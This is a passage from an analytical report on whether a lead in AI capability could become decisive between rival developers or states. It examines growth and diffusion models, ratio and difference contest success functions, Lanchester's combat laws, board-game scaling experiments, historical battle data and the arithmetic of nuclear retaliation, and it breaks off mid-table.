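where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, about 5.8%. For a Δ of 12, the cheater needs 12 months at the start of the pause, 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two. The decisive lead is a fixed distance in capability, and accumulated compute lets the cheater cover it in less time.

The answer depends heavily on Δ. Two years into the pause, the cheater would need 1.7 months if Δ were 6 and 6.5 months if it were 18. Gan offers no evidence for choosing one value over another, so the model can show how quickly a country could gain a lead of a given size, but not how large a lead it needs.

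### Whether gaps can only grow

Amadori and colleagues report two reasons for the prediction that any gap "could only grow over time" once AI systems do most AI research. Human researchers would no longer limit progress, and the systems might also overcome compute shortages by designing better chips and speeding up their production. The pace of progress would then depend "solely" on how good the best available systems are at research, and the gap would grow ever faster. The paper also quotes a pitch to investors in which Anthropic claimed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles.

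If the pace of progress depends only on a developer's own AI, however, the lead in months stays constant, because the follower repeats the leader's path with the same delay. If the leader stopped, a follower six months behind would catch up in six months.

If the laggard follows the leader's path at a fixed delay, the absolute gap still grows when progress is accelerating, but the capability ratio grows only if the percentage growth rate is rising too. In Davidson and Houlden's terms, the ratio grows if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and shrinks if r is below 1.

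Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. If the speed-up follows the hyperbolic path that a constant r above 1 implies, a six-month lead would initially equal half a year of progress at today's pace, and about 2.3 years of it 18 months later. This is the best case for the claim, and the lead measured in time would still be six months.

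Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards a vertical asymptote, such as hyperbolic growth, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. If the follower stayed a constant time behind on such a path, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would still rise but stay finite. The paper also emphasises generation time, the time better AI takes to produce the next improvement in AI. Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can take three months or more. If every generation took three months, a leader six months ahead would be only two generations ahead, however large each step was.

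Diffusion weakens the claim further. Suppose the follower does no research of its own but closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, with δ = 10.6% as in Gan's calibration. If the leader moves at a steady speed, the gap settles where diffusion lets the follower match that speed. The lead is then 1/δ, or 9.4 months, however fast the leader is going. A leader that doubles its speed eventually doubles the absolute gap, but its lead is still 9.4 months. If the leader is accelerating, or the follower does some research itself, the lead settles at less than that.

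In Gan's full-speed race, where neither side pauses, the absolute gap grows while the time lead shrinks. The race begins when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering. With Gan's equations and parameters, the absolute gap grows about elevenfold, from 0.06 to 0.64, over the 18 months the leader takes to reach the top of the index. Over the same period, the time lead falls from six months to just under five. Gan also reports that the catch-up time starts at 12 months and drops to 9.9 at its lowest point.

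For the lead to grow in months as well, the leader needs a large enough advantage in research capacity and has to keep most of its knowledge from reaching the follower. Both could happen together. Automated research might earn the leader money for more chips, and companies can use their best systems internally before releasing them, which gives rivals nothing to distil until release. Chan and colleagues warn that much of this automation could happen without outsiders noticing. But an unreleased model can still be stolen, and a follower that stole the leader's best system would close most of the gap at once.

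## Ratio and difference models of who wins a contest

A model such as Gan's gives the distance between two developers but not the chance that the stronger one wins a war, a market or an election. Economists model that chance with a contest success function, which gives each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize.

The most common formula comes from Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied lobbying:

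p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m).

C₁ and C₂ are the resources the two sides commit, and p₁ is the first side's chance of winning. Its odds are (C₁/C₂)^m, so only the ratio matters. The economist Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that his colleagues had ignored an equally interesting alternative:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C₂ − C₁))).

Here the odds are exp(k(C₁ − C₂)), so only the difference matters.

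The constants m and k determine how much an advantage is worth. If one side is twice as strong, the ratio form gives it a 67% chance of winning when m is 1, 80% when m is 2 and 89% when m is 3. In the difference form, each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds by e^k. When k is 0.04, an extra 17 units double the odds, and a lead of 58 units gives odds of ten to one. The exponent m does not depend on the unit of measurement, but k does, so counting soldiers in thousands instead of individually requires a k 1,000 times larger.

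The next table uses m = 1 and k = 0.04.

| Strengths | Ratio | Difference | Chance under the ratio form | Chance under the difference form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 2 | 10 | 67% | 60% |
| 200 against 100 | 2 | 100 | 67% | 98% |
| 1,100 against 1,000 | 1.1 | 100 | 52% | 98% |

If both sides grow tenfold, from 20 and 10 to 200 and 100, the ratio model leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged, while the difference model turns the stronger side from a modest favourite into a near-certain winner. If each side then gains 900 units, reaching 1,100 and 1,000, the difference model leaves the chances unchanged, while the ratio model makes the contest almost even.

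### What a six-month lead is worth

The ratio and difference forms can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether a constant time lead is becoming more decisive. In the next table, the follower repeats the leader's progress six months later, and capability counts as strength in the contest, again with m = 1 and k = 0.04.

| Leader's growth | Month | Leader, follower | Ratio form | Difference form |
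|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12 | 12, 6 | 67% | 56% |
| Linear | 60 | 60, 54 | 53% | 56% |
| Quadratic (t²) | 12 | 144, 36 | 80% | 98.7% |
| Quadratic (t²) | 60 | 3,600, 2,916 | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| Doubling every six months | 12 | 4, 2 | 67% | 52% |
| Doubling every six months | 24 | 16, 8 | 67% | 58% |
| Doubling every six months | 60 | 1,024, 512 | 67% | Over 99.9% |

With steady doubling and a constant time lead, the leader's chance of winning never rises above 67% under the ratio form but becomes almost certain under the difference form. Anyone who thinks a constant time lead will become decisive through growth alone is therefore assuming something like the difference form, or faster-than-exponential growth, which would also raise the ratio.

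Neither formula makes victory certain. If "decisive" means a 99% chance of winning, the ratio form requires the leader to be 99 times as strong as the follower when m is 1, but only 4.6 times as strong when m is 3. The difference form with k = 0.04 requires a lead of 115 units, whether the follower has ten units or a million.

### Peace and surrender

Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything. Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic because even a victor who meets no resistance must use resources to find the spoils and carry them off. Under the difference form with k = 0.04, a side that commits nothing against 50 units still keeps 12% of the prize.

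The choice of formula affects whether the two sides fight. Suppose each side values the prize at V and each unit of strength costs 1. If neither arms, they share the prize equally. Under the ratio form, this peace can't last, because either side could take the whole prize with the smallest force. Under the difference form, the first unit of strength adds only k/4 to a side's chance of winning, which is worth kV/4. If k is 0.04 and V is 100, that unit is worth exactly what it costs, so neither side gains by arming. If V is larger than 4/k, each side gains by arming and the peace fails. A prize as valuable as world domination could therefore start an arms race under either formula.

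The difference form also allows one side to give up. In Hirshleifer's example, k is again 0.04, but one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits 65.8 units and the second commits nothing, keeping 6.7% of the prize. The second side gains 6.7 this way, whereas if it matched its opponent, it would commit 65.8 units for an even chance at a prize it values at 100, an expected loss of 15.8.

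Under the ratio form with m = 1, the same two sides would commit 64 and 16 units. The side that cares less would win a fifth of the time, but after subtracting the 16 units it committed, it would gain only 4 on average. In Hirshleifer's example, that side gives up even though it can build strength as easily as its opponent, because it doesn't value the prize enough to match a more determined rival. A lead could likewise be decisive if the follower had the means to close it but didn't value the prize enough to do so.

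Hirshleifer also argued from military experience that reinforcements are most valuable when they take an army from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. This fits the difference form, in which the chance of winning rises fastest when the two sides are equal. In the ratio form with m = 3, it rises fastest when a side has 79% of its opponent's strength. When m is 1 or less, each extra unit of strength adds less to the chance of winning than the one before.

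He expected the ratio form to suit fighting under close to ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that stay effective. He expected the difference form to suit conflicts in which the loser has sanctuaries, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted.

These are good reasons to think that a beaten side will keep something, but they don't support everything the difference form implies. With k = 0.04, that form gives a side outnumbered 200 to 100 a 2% chance of winning, compared with 33% under the ratio form with m = 1. The difference form also makes large wars more one-sided than small ones fought at the same ratio, and it is hard to see why refuges and a distracted enemy would have that effect.

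The difference form also has a practical drawback. When the two sides value the prize differently, but not by much, Hirshleifer's model has no stable pair of commitments, and at least one side has to randomise. He attributes this partly to the assumption that every unit costs the same. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya argue in *Contest Functions* that economists have used the difference form less mainly because several models that use it lack stable solutions.

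### Lanchester's laws of combat

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled how two armies wear each other down. Let A and B be the numbers of soldiers still fighting in the first and second armies, α the rate at which each soldier in the first army puts enemies out of action, and β the same rate for each soldier in the second.

If every soldier can see and aim at the enemy, each army's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

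dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

Dividing one equation by the other gives αA dA = βB dB, so αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. This is the square law. Army A wins if αA² is greater than βB² at the start.

Suppose 2,000 soldiers fight 1,000 with equally good weapons. When the smaller army has no one left, the larger has lost only about 268 soldiers and still has √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,732. Its greater numbers help in two ways, because it has more soldiers shooting and each of them receives less of the enemy's fire.

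If the soldiers instead fire blindly into an area, the number of hits also depends on how many targets the area contains:

dA/dt = −βAB and dB/dt = −αAB.

Now α dA = β dB, so αA − βB stays constant, which is the linear law. When 2,000 soldiers fight 1,000, each side loses 1,000 and the larger army has 1,000 left.

With any given weapons, the ratio A/B determines who wins and what share of the winning army survives. The linear law can look like a difference model because the number of survivors equals the difference between the two armies. A two-to-one advantage leaves 87% of the larger army under the square law and 50% under the linear law, whether that army has 2,000 soldiers or 2 million. Adding 1,000 soldiers to each side of a battle between 2,000 and 1,000 keeps the difference the same but lowers the shares to 75% and 33%.

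Under both laws, better weapons can make up for smaller numbers. To beat an army twice its size, an army needs weapons more than four times as effective under the square law, or more than twice as effective under the linear law. If an AI lead doubled the effectiveness of one side's drones, it would offset a 1.4-to-1 disadvantage in numbers when both sides can aim, and a 2-to-1 disadvantage when they can't.

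Lanchester's battles involve no luck, so Hirshleifer treats them as the extreme case of the ratio form, in which m is infinite and the side with the larger effective force always wins. But the difference form gives the same result as k becomes infinite, and when weapons are equal, the larger army is ahead by both measures. The case for ratios therefore comes from the losses in Lanchester's model and from its trade-off between quality and numbers.

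### What each formula leaves unchanged

Multiplying both strengths by the same number doesn't change the result of the ratio form, because the multiplier cancels, and adding the same number to both doesn't change the result of the difference form. In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) started from general conditions, or axioms, and derived the formulas from them.

The key condition is that the odds in a contest between two sides depend only on their own efforts, not on any third party's. Together with some basic requirements, this implies that the odds are f(C₁)/f(C₂), where C₁ and C₂ are the two sides' efforts and f is some increasing function. If multiplying both efforts by the same number must leave the odds unchanged, f has to be a power function, C^m, which gives the ratio form. If adding the same amount to both must leave the odds unchanged, f has to be an exponential, e^(kC),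 which gives the difference form.

In *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016) defend the multiplication axiom by arguing that the chance of winning shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, such as whether we count regiments or battalions. This is a weak argument against the difference form, because anyone who changes the unit can adjust k to match. The more serious question is whether two armies would have the same chances as before if both actually doubled in size.

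A more damaging objection to the addition axiom is that, under the difference form, 1,000 soldiers have the same advantage over 999 as three have over two. Hirshleifer (2000) discusses this objection himself in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*. In a passage that Cubel and Sanchez-Pages quote, he concedes that any reasonable allowance for luck would give the army of 999 a better chance than the army of two.

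A compromise is possible. Suppose that each side has b units of strength that cost it nothing, such as refuges or favourable terrain, and the ratio form applies to the total:

p₁ = (C₁ + b)^m / ((C₁ + b)^m + (C₂ + b)^m).

A formula between the ratio and difference forms adds a constant b to each side's strength, then sets the odds of winning equal to the ratio of the two totals raised to the power m. If b is 100 and m is 4, a side with 20 units beats a side with ten 59% of the time, almost the same as under the difference form with k = 0.04. When 2,000 units face 1,000, the stronger side wins 93% of the time, close to the 94% that the ratio form gives for m = 4. A side that commits nothing still has some chance, as Hirshleifer wanted, but 1,000 units have almost no advantage over 999. The chances stay the same if both sides double their strength and then add another b units, which combines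 the ratio form's axiom (multiplying both strengths by the same factor changes nothing) with the difference form's (adding the same amount to both changes nothing). *New contest success functions* (2014) characterises the family of formulas that satisfy such a mixture, with both standard forms as special cases.

Other formulas make it possible for a lead to be completely decisive. In the family that Cubel and Sanchez-Pages derive, the difference between the two sides determines the probability itself and not the odds:

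p₁ = ½ + ½[h(C₁) − h(C₂)],

where p₁ stops at 0 and 1, and h is an increasing function that measures each side's impact. Once the gap in impact reaches 1, the stronger side always wins. If h(C) = C/100, that takes a lead of 100 units. If h is the natural logarithm, it takes a ratio of 2.72, and multiplying both strengths by the same number leaves the chances unchanged. A contest can therefore have a difference in its formula and still depend on the ratio of resources.

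In contests of persuasion, there may be no decisive lead. *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2015) models two sides that spend money to find evidence that will convince an audience, as in a lawsuit or an election. More money raises the chance of finding good evidence, but with diminishing returns. The weaker side always has some chance of winning, however much its rival spends. If the model is right, a company trying to take over a government through lobbying, as Kokotajlo imagined, would gain less and less from extra money.

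### The same contest on a logarithmic scale

The choice between ratios and differences also depends on the scale. Suppose we measure strength by its natural logarithm, so that each side has c = ln C, and apply the difference form to c:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(ln C₂ − ln C₁)))

= 1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^k)

= C₁^k / (C₁^k + C₂^k).

The last line is Tullock's ratio form, with k in place of m. If one side has 200 units and the other has 100, the logarithms are 5.30 and 4.61. When k is 1, their difference of 0.69 gives the stronger side a 67% chance of winning, the same as in the ratio form. Elo ratings and CAISI's capability scores work this way.

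It therefore makes no sense to ask whether ratios or differences decide contests until we have chosen what to measure.

The two forms make different predictions once C stands for something countable, such as chips, dollars or drones. Two countries could be in two contests at once. In the first, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to an AI system's skill at planning battles, and the difference in points determines who wins, so the outcome depends on the ratio of the two sides' compute. In the second, each side uses its compute to steer drones, the number of drones rises in proportion to compute, and the difference in drones determines who wins, so the outcome depends on the absolute gap in compute.

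### Luck that adds and luck that multiplies

Another way to choose between the forms is to consider how luck combines with effort. Jia and colleagues describe a contest in which each side's performance depends on its effort and a random shock, and the better performance wins. If performance is effort plus luck, and luck follows the extreme value distribution (a bell-like curve), this gives the difference form. If performance is effort multiplied by luck, a suitable distribution gives the ratio form. In that form, luck matters little when m is large and almost entirely decides the winner when m is near zero.

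If bad weather always grounds 50 drones, a lead of 500 drones is safe for a fleet of any size. If it instead grounds 30% of the fleet, that lead is safe for a fleet of 1,000 but not for one of 100,000.

Many contests probably lie between these cases. If each drone succeeds or fails independently, much of the luck cancels out in a large fleet, so the total variation grows only with the square root of the fleet's size. Suppose the gap between the two sides' performances has a standard deviation of five times the square root of their combined strength (an invented figure). The stronger side then wins 64% of the time with 20 units against 10, 88% with 200 against 100, and 67% with 1,100 against 1,000. As both sides grow, a fixed ratio becomes more decisive, as under the difference form, and a fixed difference becomes less decisive, as under the ratio form. Hwang (2012) constructs a broader class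 of formulas that includes both forms in *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war*.

A more specific argument for ratios applies to research. Jia and colleagues report a result by economists Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe about firms that compete to find the best design. Each firm pays for experiments, every experiment yields an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea wins. If one firm runs 200 experiments and another runs 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to produce the best idea, so the first firm wins two-thirds of the time, as in the ratio form with m = 1.

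A developer that ran ten times as many experiments as its only rival would make the best discovery 91% of the time, whether the totals were 100 and 10 or 10 million and 1 million. This assumes that both developers' experiments are equally good and that neither developer learns from the other. It also covers only who finds the best idea, which might be only slightly better than the runner-up's.

### When growth on both sides changes who wins

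The ratio form implies that if both sides double their forces, their chances of winning stay the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show why this can be wrong when one side attacks and the other defends. Military theorists often express the advantage of defence as a ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1. But the attacker would need $6 million to overcome $2 million of defences only if the ratio stayed the same as spending grew.

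Their clearest example is the search for software flaws. A flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't is a "zero day", and the attacker can use it to break in. Suppose a system has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D (neither more than N), the expected number of zero days is

A × (N − D)/N,

which is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share that the defender has missed. An attacker that spends more than N still finds only N flaws. For a system with ten flaws, the formula gives:

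| Defender's effort | Zero days for an attacker with equal effort | Zero days for an attacker with twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio is constant in each column, but growth first helps the attacker and then the defender. When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones. Once the defender has found all ten, more effort doesn't help the attacker.

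Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of an invasion. The attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front, and the defender, who doesn't know which, spreads its forces evenly. Each point has room for only one unit of troops from each side, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If the attacker has twice as many troops in total, 1.6 units get through with two units against one, and 2.4 with four against two. With ten against five, or even 100 against five, none get through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't fit more than one.

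The Second World War offers some support. France didn't extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much. In 1944, Germany had to spread its troops along the French coast because it didn't know where the Allies would land. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany might have been able to defend every likely beach, while the Allies were already running short of room on one of their landing beaches. These counterfactuals are guesses, but they show how the mechanism could work.

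With missiles, growth in both sides' forces may help only the attacker. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of destroying it. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, so four missiles produce one hit and 400 produce 100. If it takes ten hits to sink the ship, the attacker needs about 40 missiles, even though the defender has twice as many interceptors. The defender can't solve this by firing far more interceptors at once, because they would get in each other's way. Drones might be able to defend in such numbers, since they can coordinate, hover and attack several targets in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

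They expect these effects to become more important as AI improves, because software is easy to copy and both sides could greatly increase the number of flaws they find or drones they fly. For software flaws, they consider the short-term effect ambiguous. More searching should help attackers at first, but if both sides use similar AI tools, both may find the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the long run, defenders should benefit if they can find most of the flaws in their software faster than programmers introduce new ones.

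In the model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, although in practice repairs take time. The model also keeps the number of flaws fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that new technology can create new forms of attack as well as scale up existing ones. A follower that had fixed every known flaw could therefore still be vulnerable to a leader that discovered a new one.

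## What games, battles and disputes show about the two models

Researchers can tell the ratio form from the difference form by testing whether the ratio or the difference between the two sides' strengths better predicts who wins. They need to measure strength by something countable that doesn't come from the results, such as soldiers or computing power. Elo ratings can't settle the question alone, because they are calculated from who won.

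Jia and colleagues call the leading formulas "practically indistinguishable" with real data. But the studies they cite, including one of the 1986 baseball season, compare two difference-based formulas that make different assumptions about luck and give nearly the same curve. The ratio and difference forms should be easier to tell apart, because they diverge widely when contests range from small to large.

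### Board games

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the cleanest evidence. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game by playing against itself, to train about 200 models to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models at different stages of training. Each pair of opponents played 1,024 games, swapping colours for half of them.

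Programs with very little training compute played no better than random, and those with enough played perfectly. In between, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points to the best rating, whether the starting amount was small or large. This is what the ratio form predicts. Under the difference form, ratings would rise in proportion to compute, so going from 100 units to 1,000 would add ten times as many points as going from 10 to 100.

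Jones says that a program needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two-thirds of the games. The measured slope implies a slightly higher win rate. A gain of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute corresponds to an exponent m of 1.25 (500/400), so a program with twice its opponent's compute should win 70% of the time, and one with ten times as much should win 95%. The win rate would be exactly two-thirds if m were 1. That is the case in a toy contest Jones describes, where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. The research contest between firms, in which the best idea wins, works the same way. Jones suggests that Hex players might also be drawing on a pool of strategies, but says the resemblance could be a coincidence.

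Later experiments found the same pattern in other games, with a much smaller exponent. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They calculated ratings from matches within pools of 1,326 and 714 programs. The exponent for compute was 0.55 in both games, although Pentago allows up to 288 moves a turn and Connect Four only seven. With that exponent, a program with twice its opponent's compute wins 59% of games. Neumann and Gros put the exponent in Jones's data at about 1.3 and don't know why it is so much higher. The gap may come from differences between the games, or from Jones varying the depth of the neural networks as well as their width.

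The ratio stops mattering once both programs play perfectly, so a tenfold lead in compute that helps a great deal in a hard game can be useless in an easier one. In Hex, the compute needed for perfect play rises sevenfold each time the board gets one cell wider. Suppose the follower has just enough to play perfectly on a 7 × 7 board and the leader has ten times as much. They would split their games evenly on that board. By Jones's slope, the leader would win 92% of games on an 8 × 8 board and 95% on a 9 × 9 board, which neither can play perfectly.

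A program can also make up for less training by searching more moves before it plays. Jones found that on the 9 × 9 board, ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the compute used during play. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute might therefore keep up by using about 15 times as much compute on each move, so the ratio of training compute doesn't determine the winner by itself.

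Greater resources can even make a program worse. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that programs for checkers and Oware, a traditional African board game, improved as their networks grew, up to a point, and then became weaker. They hadn't reached perfect play, since Oware programs with different training settings achieved higher ratings. In both games, many lines of play converge on a small set of endings that recur often in training. The largest networks learned these endings better but became worse at early positions that mattered more.

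### Battles

Battles are a harder test because a count of soldiers leaves out much of what makes an army strong. In *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, Hwang (2009) fitted both models to 315 battles from 17th-century European wars, using the number of soldiers on each side and adjusting for the armies and war involved.

The ratio form fitted the battle results better than the difference form. Its log-likelihood, which measures how probable the recorded results are under a formula, was −188.2, compared with −200.8 for the difference form. If the battles were independent, the results were about 300,000 times as probable under the ratio form. Both formulas had the same number of adjustable constants, so extra constants don't explain the better fit. The ratio form predicted the winner only slightly more often, in 213 battles (68%) compared with 206 (65%) for the difference form.

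Hwang also fitted a broader formula with a constant, ρ, that equals 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. Hwang estimated ρ at 1.13 (standard error 0.22), which is consistent with the ratio form and about five standard errors from the difference form. Hwang calls the conclusion tentative because 17th-century wars may have been unusual.

For the Second World War, Hwang had 188 observations but only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, which ruled out fitting the difference form. The ratio form's exponent was 3.42, compared with 0.70 for the 17th century. Warfare may have become more sensitive to small advantages, but part of the increase may also come from a better measure of strength, since combat power is a composite score rather than a head count.

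The next table shows the stronger side's chance of winning, calculated with each exponent. The last column gives the advantage that side would need for a 99% chance.

| Contest | Measure of strength | m | Twice as strong | Ten times as strong | Advantage for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training compute | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | About 4,250 times |
| 17th-century battles | Soldiers | 0.70 | 62% | 83% | About 680 times |
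| Hex | Training compute | 1.25 | 70% | 95% | About 40 times |
| Second World War battles | Combat power | 3.42 | 91% | Over 99.9% | About 4 times |

The last column shows that the ratio form is of little use for identifying a decisive lead without the exponent. The column also extrapolates far beyond the data. The average army in Hwang's 17th-century data had about 21,000 soldiers, so an army 680 times as large would have had 14 million.

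Numbers are also only part of an army's strength. Jia and colleagues point out that morale, intelligence and logistics affect the result but are hard to count. In *On the Production of Victory*, Rotte and Schmidt (2002) weighed superior numbers against non-material factors in battles from 1600 to 1973. They present their estimates as contrary to the emphasis on technology in other work of the time.

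### Losses at Kursk and in the Ardennes

Testing Lanchester's laws requires daily records of both sides' losses. Such records exist for two large battles of the Second World War, Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes in 1944–45. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that many versions of the equations fitted about equally well, and that none of the basic laws fitted particularly well.

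*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports that when Lucas and Turkes combined soldiers and weapons into one measure of strength, the laws explained about 30% of the variation in daily losses in the Ardennes and about 10% at Kursk. In earlier work on the Ardennes, an analysis of ten days of fighting favoured the linear law, but *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) used the whole campaign and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

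Other researchers divided Kursk into four phases according to what the armies were doing, such as attacking prepared defences or withdrawing. Each law then explained about 80% of the variation in losses. But a model that predicted the average loss for each phase did just as well, so knowing daily troop numbers as well as the phase barely improved the predictions.

Pincombe and colleagues found a pattern at Kursk that contradicts the square law. On days when the Soviets had more soldiers relative to the Germans, they also suffered a larger share of the losses. One proposed explanation is that commanders sent more soldiers where they expected heavier fighting, but Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this alone would create the pattern. They also found that Soviet losses closely followed the amount of German small-arms fire multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, as the linear law would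 suggest. But for most of the battle, the amount the Germans fired was unrelated to their number of soldiers, so a head count was a poor measure of the force they were using.

The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) concludes that Lanchester's equations failed on both campaigns, but Hwang cites two studies that confirmed them for the American capture of Iwo Jima. Iwo Jima was a small island that Japan couldn't reinforce, which is closer to the uniform battlefield that Hirshleifer thought would suit the ratio form.

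The results from Kursk and the Ardennes weaken the case for using the square law to predict large wars, but they don't support the difference form. The studies compared Lanchester's laws with each other, and two battles between forces of fairly stable size can't show what would happen if both sides were ten times larger.

### Disputes between states

Most conflicts between states never lead to a battle. Political scientists usually measure the balance of power in these disputes with the capability ratio, which is one state's share of the two states' combined capabilities. They measure capabilities with an index of total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. If the capability ratio is used as a state's probability of winning, it is the ratio form with m = 1.

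Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel, in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), found that the standard capability ratio predicts the outcomes of military disputes barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to combine the same data more flexibly, and their new score improved on guessing by about ten times as much. That improvement is still modest, but it shows that the data contained information the standard ratio had missed. The problem was partly how the index behind the ratio weighs and combines its components, such as by giving steel and population equal weight in every period.

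Most of these disputes end in stalemate, but the standard contest formulas always produce a winner. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the ratio form in which a side wins only if it outperforms its opponent by a set factor. If that factor is three and m is 1, a side that is twice as strong wins 40% of the time, loses 14% of the time and otherwise reaches a stalemate. To have a 99% chance of winning, it would need to be 297 times as strong, compared with 99 times in the standard ratio form. A lead that reliably prevents defeat could therefore be far too small to guarantee victory.

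Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that the usual gross measures, such as GDP, overstate the power of poor, populous countries because they include what a country must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. Beckley approximates the net resources left after this spending by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, the more populous country has a quarter of the other's power by this measure. Beckley finds that net measures predict the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than gross ones.

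Beckley's measure is equivalent to population multiplied by the square of income per person, so income per person counts for more than population. Lanchester's square law does the opposite, because it squares the number of soldiers but not their effectiveness. If a lead in AI mainly raised output per person, it would count for much more under Beckley's measure than under Lanchester's. A country's total stock of AI chips is also a gross figure, since some chips are tied up serving customers.

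### Applying the results to AI

States and commanders usually have some choice about whether to fight, which biases the evidence from wars. An army that expects to lose badly may retreat or surrender, so no battle enters the data. An outnumbered army that stays to fight often has another advantage, such as good terrain or a better general. Recorded battles therefore probably make troop numbers look less important than they are, and the true exponent could be higher than Hwang's 0.70.

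The strength a side uses can also depend on how the contest is going. Jia and colleagues give the example of basketball teams that rest their best players once they are far ahead. An earlier study by Jia left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because effort in the last quarter no longer affected the result. A leading state may similarly commit only part of its strength against a weak opponent.

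Board games avoid these problems. The programs have to play, no third party can join the weaker side, and researchers know exactly how much compute each player received. But the rules are fixed, both players use the same basic method, and neither can attack the other's computers or invent a new kind of move. The experiments were also tiny by current standards. Jones's largest training runs used about 10¹⁷ operations, while Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is more than 600 million times larger.

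If the results did carry over, a lead of a few months would be useful but far from decisive. If effective compute grew 14-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, a leader six months ahead would have 3.7 times as much as its rival. It would then win 67% of contests with the exponent from Connect Four and 84% with the one from Hex. To have a 99% chance of winning, it would need a lead of about 38 months with the first exponent and 17 months with the second. Six months would be enough for a 99% chance if the exponent were as high as the one for Second World War battles, but that exponent applies to combat power, and nobody knows how much combat power a given amount of compute would provide.

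The comparisons of American and Chinese models by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute can't fill this gap, because they test models on tasks, not against each other. If the 14-fold difference in odds between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro carried over to direct contests, GPT-5.5 would win 93% of negotiations or cyber battles, but that carry-over is only an assumption. A model that solves more tasks might still have a weakness that a particular opponent can exploit. As Jones notes, a single rating is useless in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one option and loses to another.

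## When an absolute level of capability decides

In the ratio and difference models, any extra strength improves a side's chances a little. Other outcomes depend on whether a side can do a particular thing at all. For example, Kimi K3's partial credit on the Chrome test was useless to someone who needed a working exploit.

On this threshold view, a lead in AI becomes decisive when it gives one side an ability that is enough to prevail over its rival. Until then, a higher capability ratio adds little. The most important candidate is the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them.

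### The arithmetic of retaliation

Suppose a country has N warheads and a surprise attack destroys each one with probability e. On average, N × (1 − e) warheads survive. If N is 1,000, that means 50 survive when e is 95% and one survives when e is 99.9%. The size of the attacker's arsenal isn't in the formula, so attackers with 2,000 and 20,000 warheads would leave the same number of survivors on average if their attacks were equally effective.

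An attacker can raise e by using more weapons. If one warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a missile silo, two have a 99% chance and three a 99.9% chance, assuming they fail independently. But this works only against targets whose position the attacker knows, so extra warheads help much less against a submarine it hasn't located.

An average of one survivor is also less reassuring than it sounds. If the warheads survive or perish independently, the chance that none survives is e^N:

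| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average survivors out of 1,000 | Chance that none survives | Average survivors out of 300 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | Almost zero | 15 | Almost zero |
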